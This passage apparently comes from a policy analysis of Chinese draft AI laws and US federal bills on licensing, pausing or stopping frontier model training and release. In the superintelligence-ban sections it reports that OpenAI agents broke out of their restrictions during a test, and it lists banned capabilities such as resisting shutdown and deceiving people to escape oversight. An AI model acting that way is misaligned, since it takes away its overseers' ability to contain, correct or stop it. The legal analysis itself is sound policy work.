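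The revisions mostly add support for the industry, more routes of appeal and limits on liability. Wang and colleagues likewise see a shift towards incentives between versions 1.0 and 2.0. Despite criticism, the team kept a licensing system in version 3.0, while its rivals dropped the permit for research and development.

### The Scholars' Draft and its "critical AI"

Zhang, Yang and colleagues published *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, which became known as the Scholars' Draft, on 16 March 2024, a month before version 2.0 of the Model Law. Article 49 requires developers and providers to obtain a licence where another law or administrative regulation calls for one, but it doesn't create a licence itself.

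The draft mentions permits for particular uses. Article 75 requires licences for testing autonomous vehicles on roads, which happens after a car's software exists but before the car goes on sale. Article 72 requires the usual medical licences. The draft would not require a permit to train or release a large general-purpose model.

It relies instead on special duties for "critical AI". This category covers AI used in critical information infrastructure, AI with a significant impact on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models that reach "a certain level in terms of compute, parameters, and scale of use". If a model has to reach the required level on all three measures, none could qualify before release, because the scale of use is unknown until people use the model. If one or two are enough, the authorities could designate a model from the compute and parameters in its training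 plan, but the draft leaves the levels to later rules.

Once a provider receives notice that its AI is critical, it has seven working days to register on a national platform. The authority then has 30 working days to record the registration or ask for more documents. Critical AI also requires

- a dedicated security unit and a named person responsible for it;
- security measures that the developer plans, builds and operates together with the AI;
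- a risk assessment at least once a year, with a report to the authorities;
- an emergency plan.

The second of these would ideally start in the planning stage. But a developer that learns of its model's status only after release can't plan security from the beginning, so the duty works only for developers who correctly guess that they will be designated.

Article 77 could apply sooner. It requires developers of general AI to make it safe through "value alignment" and other techniques, assess its safety regularly, and report the results to the authorities. General AI is defined as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in several fields, which arguably already includes large chatbot models. The article sets no date for the first report, but its duties fall on developers rather than providers, so the authorities could argue that these duties begin during training.

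Fines for serious violations can reach RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover, and officials can order the company to suspend the business concerned. Because the RMB 50 million limit does not depend on turnover, a new laboratory could face a larger fine under the draft than it could under the Model Law for unlicensed development.

Article 95 excludes "AI scientific research activities" and free and open-source AI from the entire law. These exclusions relieve universities of most of the law's burden, but they may also exempt some of the most powerful models. The draft does not define scientific research, so a company could describe a whole training run as research until it had a product to sell. A developer that published its weights free of charge might have no duties under the law.

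### One laboratory under both drafts

Suppose the invented developer is a Chinese laboratory planning a large general-purpose model, and it needs 90 days before training to design the model and label data. Suppose also that each law is in force, the laboratory's documents are complete and the authority takes all the time the law allows. The table shows the laboratory's duties under version 1.0 of the Model Law, if the model is on the negative list and if it is not, and under the Scholars' Draft.

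| Day | Model Law, listed | Model Law, unlisted | Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| −145 | Applies for a permit to develop the model | No application | No application |
| −90 | Receives a decision and, if it is positive, starts design and labelling | Starts design and labelling, with a system for managing risks | Starts design and labelling |
| 0 to 100 | Trains the model and evaluates its safety | Trains the model | Trains the model; may owe safety reports under Article 77 |
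| 145 | Applies for a permit to provide the model, if the first permit doesn't cover this | No application | No application |
| 200 | Releases the model and displays its permit number | Releases the model after security tests | Releases the model after a risk assessment |
| 214 | Nothing further | Last day to file | Nothing yet |
| 220 | Nothing further | Waits for its filing number | Registers, if it received a notice on day 210 |

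For a listed model, the laboratory must apply 25 days before it signs its chip contract on day −120, and it won't have an answer until 30 days after signing. It can delay signing, but Article 25 requires suitable facilities, and the authority might not accept a laboratory without chips. A conditional contract, which takes effect only if the permit is granted, could solve the problem at some extra cost.

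A refusal on day −90 would prevent the laboratory from creating the model. None of the enacted laws in the earlier sections gives an authority that power. The laboratory could train an unlisted model without permission, so the Model Law's effect on this run depends almost entirely on what the negative list includes, and that list has not been written.

It is unclear how the Model Law treats internal use from day 110. The laboratory probably doesn't need a permit to provide the model, because staff who use it in-house aren't offering it to the public. The development permit might cover ordinary office work, depending on its scope. The Scholars' Draft requires a risk assessment before release, but that comes too late to cover the first 90 days of internal use.

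### Objections and the drafters' replies

Several contributors to the DigiChina forum criticised the Model Law for leaving the list's contents open. Mingli Shi warned that a long or vague list could hold back the technology, even though the drafters had chosen a negative list to avoid that. Jason Zhou also found it unclear how the list would relate to the science ministry's ethics reviews of research.

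The drafters replied in the Cologne interview that the national regulator would update the list regularly, using the factors in the law. This explains how the list would keep up with the technology but not what it would contain. Leaving the contents out of a statute makes sense because a legislature can't amend a law every time models improve. The drafters could still have given examples, or required the regulator to consult developers before adding an item. Wang Jun, one of the drafters, had argued that "clear and specified obligations can significantly improve the business environment." Her argument supports publishing a precise list, but the draft leaves the list blank.

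Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, said that companies already carry out security assessments and file under several sets of rules, and that another set could make compliance harder, though he thought they could fold some of the new duties into existing programmes. The drafters compared China's current AI rules to "patches" for particular problems and their own law to a "tailored suit". Their draft incorporates parts of the existing rules, such as the labelling of AI-generated content. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) adds that version 2.0 separates licensing from registration to avoid excessive compliance burdens. Whether a single system would make compliance simpler or harder depends on whether it replaced the existing ones or was added to them.

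Shi doubted that a National AI Office could end the rivalry between regulators, known in Chinese as "nine dragons governing water". China's privacy law of 2021 gave the Cyberspace Administration a coordinating role, yet several ministries still share the work. Shi concluded that the Office would need explicit powers and that the law would have to limit those of existing agencies. Version 1.0 is clearer about the Office's powers than about those limits, because under Article 12 other departments keep their responsibilities and are asked to cooperate. Such overlap is more serious when development requires a permit, because a developer might need two approvals if two agencies both claimed authority over a training run.

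Qiheng Chen pointed out that version 1.0 treated open-source models like any others, although researchers who publish them may lack the means to comply with continuing duties. The open-source provisions of version 2.0 only partly address this, because the tax relief and protection from lawsuits they offer don't shorten the wait for a permit.

Wang and colleagues contrast the Model Law's centralised and precautionary approach with the Scholars' Draft, which they say supports innovation by reducing the burden at early stages. Their favourable account of the rival draft is more notable because all five of their names also appear among the creators of version 3.0 of the Model Law. They recommend that China legislate in phases, starting with guidance from courts and agencies, local experiments and small laws for urgent problems. A local experiment would be a poor test of a training permit, though,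 because a developer could rent chips in another province.

Johanna Costigan, a writer on China, thought the Model Law would make AI development more transparent, to the party-state if not to the public. Other critics did not mention this benefit. An authority that receives applications for training runs learns who is planning them, even if it approves them all. A notification would provide much of that information and burden the developer far less.

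### Where China's national AI law stands

China has announced an AI law but has not passed one. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans as a bill to submit to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. According to Wang and colleagues, the Standing Committee's own 2024 plan was vaguer and listed only "projects" related to the healthy development of AI, for preparatory work. In April 2024, Akin Gump noted that the official draft was not public. In August 2024, the science ministry confirmed that the law was on the State Council's agenda.

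Kim's *中国政府のAI規制* (2026), a lawyer's collection of Chinese rules on AI dated 19 July 2026, lists twelve national laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, but no general AI law. The collection may not be complete, but it would be surprising if it left out a new national law on AI.

Scholars' drafts have had a mixed record in China. According to the DigiChina forum's introduction, a government office asked a CASS team to work on a privacy law, and the team produced a draft in 2005. The project then stalled for years, and little of that draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021. In other cases, scholars' proposals have fed directly into official bills. The CASS team said it stayed in constant contact with regulators while writing version 2.0, which suggests that it had access to them but not that they endorsed the draft.

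The two groups also debate each other. Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan both contributed to Yang, Zhang and colleagues' 2024 symposium, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*. The journal's editors wrote in their introduction that most scholars now favoured faster AI legislation but still disagreed about the law's aims, structure and specific rules. One of those disagreements is whether to license development, which a ministry couldn't settle alone under the Administrative Licensing Law.

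## Government permission to develop a model: US federal bills

No federal law has ever required a developer to get permission before training a model. Members of Congress have proposed such a requirement, most ambitiously in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, sponsored the bill. It would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, stop all training of large models until that department had written safety rules, and permanently ban "superintelligence". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

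### Permission to develop, or only to release?

Press reports differ on what a developer would need permission for once the pause ended. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) mentions only federal approval before deployment. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would submit "pre-development plans" to the department and get its final approval before public deployment. On these accounts, the department would learn of a planned training run but could only block deployment of the finished model.

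Other reports describe permission required at an earlier stage. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute an advanced model, and approval before deploying it. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) also describes a permit to work on advanced AI.

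The reports are compatible if the government authorises the company, receives a plan for each model and approves each release. The penalties support this reading. Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* says that a company could lose its authorisation for breaking the rules, and that the criminal provisions distinguish decision-makers at authorised companies from outsiders. These provisions would make little sense if the government approved only finished models. The bill therefore appears to require a company to get permission to develop models, but not separate permission for each training run.

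| Step | Latest day for the invented run | Can the department refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation of the company | 0, or earlier if "develop" includes designing the model | Yes |
| Plan for the model | 0, or earlier on the same reading | Unclear |
| Approval to deploy | 200, or 110 if "deploy" includes internal use | Yes |

The plan matters most for a company that already has its authorisation. If the department can reject a plan, every large run needs approval. Otherwise, submitting the plan is only a notification, and the company can start training the next day. Roll Call describes the plans as part of the rules the department would write, so Congress may be letting the department decide whether it can reject them.

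### Which models count as advanced

The House bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The EU uses the same threshold, and California's is ten times as high.

The new department's secretary would adjust the figure every year. Wilkins describes this as total authority to define "advanced". The power would be unusually broad compared with the American texts covered so far. Under S. 2938, for instance, the Secretary of Energy could change the threshold only if Congress approved by joint resolution.

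Each year, the secretary could reasonably raise the threshold because the largest training runs had grown, or lower it because algorithms had improved. But a secretary who disliked the permit system could also use this power to undo much of the law. If the threshold were raised to 10^27, for example, the hypothetical developer would no longer need a permit.

### A pause with no end date

The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. During the pause, The Standard reports, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy an unreleased one. Teknófilo notes that developers could still work on a model to remove certain dangerous abilities or to make it inoperative.

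The effect on the invented run depends on when the pause begins.

| The pause begins on day | State of the run | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| −60 | The developer has committed its chips but not started | It cannot start, though it could use the chips for smaller models |
| 3 | 6×10^24 FLOP used | It must stop by day 5, when the model would cross the threshold |
| 50 | 10^26 FLOP used | It must stop, and it keeps a half-trained model |
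| 150 | Training is over and staff are using the model | It cannot fine-tune or release the model |
| 250 | The model is on the market | It can keep selling the model but cannot fine-tune it |

On day 3, officials might argue that the developer must stop immediately because it is already building a system that will qualify. On day 150, the staff's right to keep using the model would depend on whether internal use counts as deployment.

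Freezing a released model also creates a safety risk. If doctors discovered that the model gave wrong doses for a common drug, the developer would normally fine-tune it to correct the error. The developer could not do so under the exception, which covers only certain dangerous abilities, not wrong doses. It could still add a filter, warn its customers or withdraw the product.

The length of the pause is uncertain. Large agencies nearly always have vacancies, so the "fully staffed" condition could be hard to meet if a court read it literally. The president, who would nominate the secretary, could extend the pause by leaving posts empty. The industry would have an unusual reason to lobby for its own regulator to be funded and staffed quickly.

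### The permanent ban on superintelligence

The ban on artificial superintelligence has no compute threshold and would continue after the pause. The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have published two definitions of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from early September, includes AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Their 23 September statement, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that *exceeds* human performance across *most* domains.

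The first version could have covered products already on sale, because a chatbot that translates, writes code and passes professional examinations arguably matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. The second version is narrower, but it still does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or with the best expert in each field.

Both versions have an alternative test that extends the ban to a system capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government, even if the system is worse than people at most things.

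The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" capabilities. Teknófilo lists these as the ability to

- substantially accelerate AI research;
- enter protected infrastructure without permission;
- resist being shut down;
- help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- improve itself autonomously;
- deceive people to escape their oversight.

The first of these may be the hardest to apply. Casar told reporters that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes as AI building better versions of itself without human input. But a coding assistant that doubles the output of a laboratory's engineers also accelerates AI research substantially, even though people direct its work. The ban could therefore cover a product that software companies in every industry buy.

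In the same statement, the sponsors wrote that AI models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. If they are right, some existing models would break the ban, and developers would have to alter or withdraw them as soon as it took effect. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

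Before training, a developer can only forecast whether its model will resist shutdown. The bill partly deals with this uncertainty by limiting its criminal penalties to people who break the rules "recklessly", which in American criminal law usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. A company that trained a much larger model after its smaller test models had begun to resist shutdown would be easier to convict than one that had seen no warning.

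HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports that the proposed ban extends to owning or funding superintelligence. An investor could therefore break the law by funding a company whose stated aim is to build such a system, even before the company has rented any chips.

### Inspections and penalties

According to Wilkins, the secretary would get complete access to AI laboratories' digital and physical infrastructure, including their data centres. The department would then depend less on developers and whistleblowers to learn of a training run. Inspectors in a data centre could see that tens of thousands of chips were working on one job and ask for the plan.

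Inspectors with access might still not notice a dangerous event in time. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken out of their restrictions in July. A new department would be watching several companies at once and would know less about each system than the engineers who built it.

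If the department judged a system dangerous, it could order the company to disconnect it from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative.

Outsiders and decision-makers at authorised companies could face fines and up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare this with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other staff could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry, with a right to review and possible exemptions for whistleblowers. The company could lose its authorisation and forfeit equipment and intellectual property connected with the breach, though it could appeal. According to HK01, the government could also dissolve the company, which the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty".

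These penalties are far heavier than any American penalty for developers described in the earlier sections. They would also work against a start-up with no revenue, whose fine under the Chinese Model Law would be zero. But prosecutors and juries could be reluctant to use such severe penalties for a late plan or an incomplete form, so a law whose only penalties were prison and dissolution would need to add lighter ones for smaller breaches.

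### The argument over this bill

Sanders's office presents the bill as a way to hold AI companies to their earlier promises. It quotes promises by Meta to "stop development", by OpenAI to "halt further development" and by Anthropic to pause scaling or delay deployment if safeguards fell behind. But those promises applied only if a company's own safeguards were inadequate. The bill's pause would also apply to companies with excellent safeguards, because no department would yet exist to assess them.

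Casar argued that no other industry runs on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk, and that advanced AI is less regulated than a food truck. The food truck comparison supports requiring approval before release more than it supports requiring permission to develop, because a food truck owner needs a permit to sell food but not to test recipes at home. The sponsors' comparison with nuclear weapons fits a development permit better, since a weapon is dangerous as soon as it is built.

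The incident at OpenAI supports the sponsors' position on timing. The agents escaped during a test, so a law requiring approval only before public release would not have prevented it. A review of the company's plan before development might have, if the reviewers had asked how the company would contain the model during tests and had recognised a poor answer.

Some employees of the leading companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't gamble on it. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the current path.

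The main objection is that other countries would keep training. President Trump described AI as a race that the US is leading, and told the United Nations that his administration would encourage superintelligence rather than rein it in. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements and to use export controls against foreign development of superintelligence, but the American pause would begin without waiting for either. American companies could resume under the department's rules once those were ready, even if negotiations were still going on, but the longer the department took, the more time foreign developers would have to catch up.

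Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban, calling for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach an AI agreement that each side could verify and enforce. His position suggests that the bill would struggle to win support even from some groups that want Congress to act.

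Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI, and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies regardless of a model's purpose. A small model that reads X-rays would stay below it, but a very large model trained only for drug discovery would have to wait.

### Earlier proposals for a licence

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a licensing system in September 2023 in a short framework rather than a bill. An independent oversight body would have licensed companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents.

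These conditions concerned the company's practices, so the body could have judged them before any particular model existed. But the framework set no compute threshold and did not specify whether a company needed a licence before it started training. When the two senators introduced S. 2938 in 2025, they put the decisive check at release, which the next section covers.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, was more precise about which models it wanted to license. Its 2024 draft bill for Congress sorted AI systems into tiers by how dangerous they might become. According to the initial figures quoted in thezvi's *RTFB*, a system was of low concern if its final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP, and of medium concern if it used at least that much and didn't meet the test for a higher tier. The draft described medium-concern systems as having a small chance of acquiring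 a capability that could pose major security risks.

The draft required permits only for the high-concern tier, which began at 10^26 FLOP, so the hypothetical developer would have needed one before day 0. A developer of a medium-concern system had lighter duties, mainly to register its plans and test the model during training. The tiers were a sensible response to uncertainty because they put the strictest requirements on the runs whose results were hardest to predict. Counting only the "final training run" was a weakness because a developer could have split its training into stages.

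Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, and four colleagues from both parties introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, S. 5616, on 19 December 2024. The bill would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to guard against extreme biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. In April 2024, Romney and three of his co-sponsors had published a framework under which a developer would notify the government before a large training run, build in safeguards during development, and need a licence before release.

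The bill kept that broad division, with oversight during development and an official decision before deployment. For the invented run, the government would have learned of the plan before day 0 but could not have refused until the model was finished. S. 5616 combined early notice, like the EU's, with approval at release, like China's. Compared with the Center for AI Policy's draft, it gave officials more evidence for their decision, since they could test a real model, but left them unable to prevent the model's creation.

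### A moratorium on data centres

Sanders had already proposed to intervene earlier than any training permit would. His Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214, which the U.S. Senate (2026) printed on 25 March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is his partner on the proposal, and LegiScan (2026) dates the House version, H.R. 9442, to 24 June.

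The moratorium would not stop the invented run, whose developer rents or owns existing chips on day −120, but it would affect later runs. The bill would also forbid upgrades to AI data centres, so developers could not replace the chips in existing centres with faster ones. American developers would share a roughly fixed supply of computing power, and a company could do a much larger run only by taking capacity from other work or finding it abroad. Better algorithms would still let developers build more capable models with the same chips.

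Construction is easier to observe than training. An inspector can see a building site and a new power line, whereas a training run looks from the outside like any other work in a data centre. But a moratorium on construction is a very crude rule, because the same building could be used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions with a harmless one, and the moratorium blocks both uses.

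The bill's purposes also go well beyond catastrophic risk. *Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the bill, begins its findings with warnings from industry leaders. Elon Musk, for example, warns that AI and robots will replace all jobs, and Dario Amodei warns that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs. To end the moratorium, a law would have to protect working families, privacy, civil rights and the future of humanity. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would clearly address the last of these but probably not all the others, so passing it might not be enough to let construction resume.

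Data centres have attracted more public opposition than training runs have. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes cites a count of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026, with about 33 restrictive measures passing. Voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Landes points out that these votes do not amount to support for banning a kind of AI. Voters who are satisfied once a data centre pays for its own electricity have no obvious reason to care how much computation it performs.

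### The bills after the November elections

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. The next day, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original House sponsor of the superintelligence bill, called for a pause, regulation and a ban to be the party's first priorities. Casar had made a similar case in September. Wilkins thinks it is not yet clear whether more moderate Democrats will support the bill.

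| Proposal | Stage at which government could refuse | Status after the elections |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Licensing of the company; timing unclear | Never a bill |
| Center for AI Policy draft (2024) | Before training, for the high-concern tier | Never introduced |
| S. 5616 (2024) | Before release | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| S. 4214 and H.R. 9442 (2026) | Construction, through a general ban | In committee |
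| S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 (2026) | Authorisation of the company, and again before release | In committee |

S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 are the Senate and House versions of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The Senate version is before the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version is before the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform.

Bills that have not become law lapse when a Congress ends. S. 5616 lapsed about two weeks after it was introduced, and Romney left the Senate at the same time. The four bills still in committee will lapse when the new Congress opens in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, which is very unlikely. Their sponsors can reintroduce them under new numbers and with changes.

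A Democratic majority could then give the superintelligence bill hearings and perhaps a vote, but Trump could veto it until his term ends in January 2029. The Standard notes that his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing even for the release of new models. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each house, so the sponsors would need many Republican votes.

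## US federal measures that act at release

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require companies to get permission before developing a large model. Other recent federal measures leave developers free to start training, and most of them intervene around release, through either a gate or a stop power. A *gate* blocks release until someone approves it. Under China's filing system, for example, a developer with a finished chatbot must wait for a filing number before the public can use it. A *stop power* lets a developer release a model without asking anyone, but allows the government to halt it if it has a reason.

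A law that requires approval before release lets officials see each model first, but it delays every model, and an agency that does nothing keeps even harmless ones off the market. A power to block releases places no burden on most developers, but dangerous models get through if the agency does not act. Officials can't use that power in time unless they learn of the danger, so it works best alongside reporting duties or inspections.

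### Executive Order 14409: voluntary access

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order asks companies to let federal agencies examine a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Companies can decline, and the order gives agencies no authority to delay a release, whatever they find. It also rules out mandatory licensing of development or release.

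The order applies to "covered frontier models", which officials had until 1 August to define. They select models by cyber capability, using a classified benchmarking process. Because officials need a model to test, a developer can't calculate from its training plan whether the order will cover its model, as it could with a compute threshold. A model excellent at biology but poor at hacking would presumably fall outside the category.

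Suppose the invented developer gives its model to several electricity companies on day 170 and to the public on day 200. If it volunteers, the agencies can examine the model from day 140, which is 40 days after the training run ends and 30 days after staff start using it. The new order, unlike Executive Order 14110, does not require anyone to report a planned run. It also sets no limits on internal use. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and AI technology. This could help protect a model during training, but it also depends on cooperation.

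The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, if officials define the category too narrowly or if the review period is too short. Companies that volunteer may get closer help with security, but they may also face more probing questions about their models' architecture and training data, and attackers might target the federal systems that store the answers. A company that expects a bad result therefore has a reason not to volunteer, even though officials would most want to examine that company.

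### S. 2938: a gate that the developer can open

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Every covered developer would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, model weights and details of the training. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without meeting these requirements.

This bar applies to deployment, which the bill defines as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to an advanced system "outside the custody of the developer". The hypothetical developer's staff can therefore use the model from day 110 without deploying it, even to help build its successor. Giving the model to a business partner would count as deployment. Giving it to outside testers might too, because the definition has no exception for evaluation. Theft of the weights would not count, because the definition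 requires an action by the developer.

The definition is less clear about paid online services such as chatbots, because the company selling access usually keeps the weights on servers it controls. If the phrase about custody describes the *system*, selling that access is not deployment, and the bar applies mainly to companies that hand over their weights. The chatbot is covered if the phrase describes the *access*, which is the more plausible reading because the bill mentions open-source release only as one example of deployment. A drafter could remove the doubt by referring to access by anyone other than the developer's staff.

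Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the bill as forcing developers to submit their models for testing before they reach the market. But the bill does not require a model to pass. The programme gives the developer a report on the risks it finds and recommends ways to contain them. The Secretary of Energy has no express power to keep a model off the market because of a bad report, so a developer can meet the bill's condition for release by cooperating with the testing.

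The participation requirement could still delay a release for a long time. If the department is halfway through its tests on day 200, the developer could argue that it is participating and may release its model, while the department could reply that participation includes waiting for the results. The bill does not specify which reading is correct or set a deadline for the tests.

The duty to cooperate begins much earlier than the bar on deployment. A covered developer includes a company that is "taking steps to initiate a training run", so the Secretary could ask for the invented developer's training data and architecture before day 0. Refusing would cost the developer at least $1 million a day. The bill does not require the developer to announce the run, so the Secretary would first have to learn of it another way. The Secretary could then request only information that the programme needs.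 The bill gives the Secretary no power to stop the run.

The same minimum fine applies to unlawful deployment. A developer that released its model on day 200 without taking part would owe at least $30 million after 30 days. The section sets no maximum, so a court could impose more on a company that could treat $30 million as an ordinary business expense.

S. 2938 could also lead to rules that apply before training. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, including licensing requirements and automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation in September 2025 and has not become law.

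### The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models

The US government has already used export controls to stop access to AI models without a licensing law. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Anthropic halted access to two of its models because of these controls. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and that Anthropic restored access the next day. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required the suspension of a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

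Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Congress did not design them to test whether a model is safe, and Anthropic had not needed an AI licence to offer its models. The accounts describe a suspension of access. They do not mention a published finding, a hearing, a fixed end date, or an order to stop training or internal use.

The episode shows that a government can quickly improvise a stop power. Developers might prefer a law that defines such a power, because they can't prepare for a standard they have never seen. Without a known standard, the public also can't judge whether officials acted too harshly or too late. The suspension may make the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409 more attractive, since a developer would rather hear of a problem on day 140 than lose its customers on day 210. The Congressional Research Service suggests that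 Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the draft ranged from research funding to safety rules and, as a single bill, would have had to go through as many as eight House committees. The draft was therefore split into separate bills. Eleven of them cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

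The draft would have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models for three years, or longer if Congress extended the period. It would have left in place state laws on how people use AI. A state could still have regulated a hospital's use of a chatbot, but it could not have adopted pre-training duties like those in SB 1047.

The rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This stop power covers far more of a model's life cycle than the gate in S. 2938. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's, with thresholds of more than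 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.

The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets short deadlines for the steps that follow.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a government-licensed independent verifier. If the verifier determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. Suppose the invented developer is in this group and its verifier reaches that conclusion on day 60.

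| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 60 | The verifier concludes that the unfinished model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| 63 | It refers the matter, and the Secretary issues an urgent provisional order the same day; training stops at about 1.3×10^26 FLOP |
| 73 | Last day for the developer to request an expedited hearing |
| 103 | The Secretary decides on a request made on day 73, and issues a final order |
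| 108 | The provisional order would have lapsed without a final order |
| 193 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it |

The Secretary would bear the burden of proof at the hearing but could also choose the hearing officer. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review the provisional order until there was a final order. A developer could therefore lose 45 days of training before a judge heard its case. Once the order was final, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Suing would not automatically suspend the order. Violating an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

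Because the power covers "development", the Secretary could in theory use it before training, but would struggle to show that a model that doesn't exist yet presents a "present or impending" risk. The Secretary's case would be strongest for a successor to a model that had already behaved dangerously. As under SB 53, the invented developer could also argue that its model was not yet a "frontier model" before day 50.

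An order against an existing model could also restrict future training. Unless otherwise specified in the order, it would cover any later model trained in substantial part on the first model's outputs, weights or internal representations. If the Secretary suspended the invented model on day 210, its developer could not avoid the order by distilling the model into a smaller one.

### The FRONTIER Act's other duties

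Under the FRONTIER Act, a large frontier developer also may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid a fee. Like New York's version, the statement is a notification rather than a request for approval to train, and it identifies the company but not its planned training runs. The penalty for having no statement is $10,000 a day, ten times New York's.

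Under the federal bill, a company would have 90 days after becoming a large frontier developer to file the statement and publish its safety framework. If the hypothetical developer first qualified on day 0, both would be due on day 90, when the training run would have used 1.8×10^26 FLOP. California expects the framework on day 0. But the federal bill directs officials to set minimum requirements for frameworks, while California leaves their content to the companies.

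A developer counts as large only if it has both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. As under SB 53, a start-up with no revenue would therefore be exempt from the main duties, which here are the statement, the framework and the yearly audit. The Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it.

The bill would give officials several ways to learn about dangers before release. Large developers would summarise the catastrophic risks of internal use every three months, and verifiers would assess internal use at the largest developers. All frontier developers would have to report loss of control or theft of a model's weights within 72 hours. Unlike California's law, the bill would require a report of theft even if nobody was hurt.

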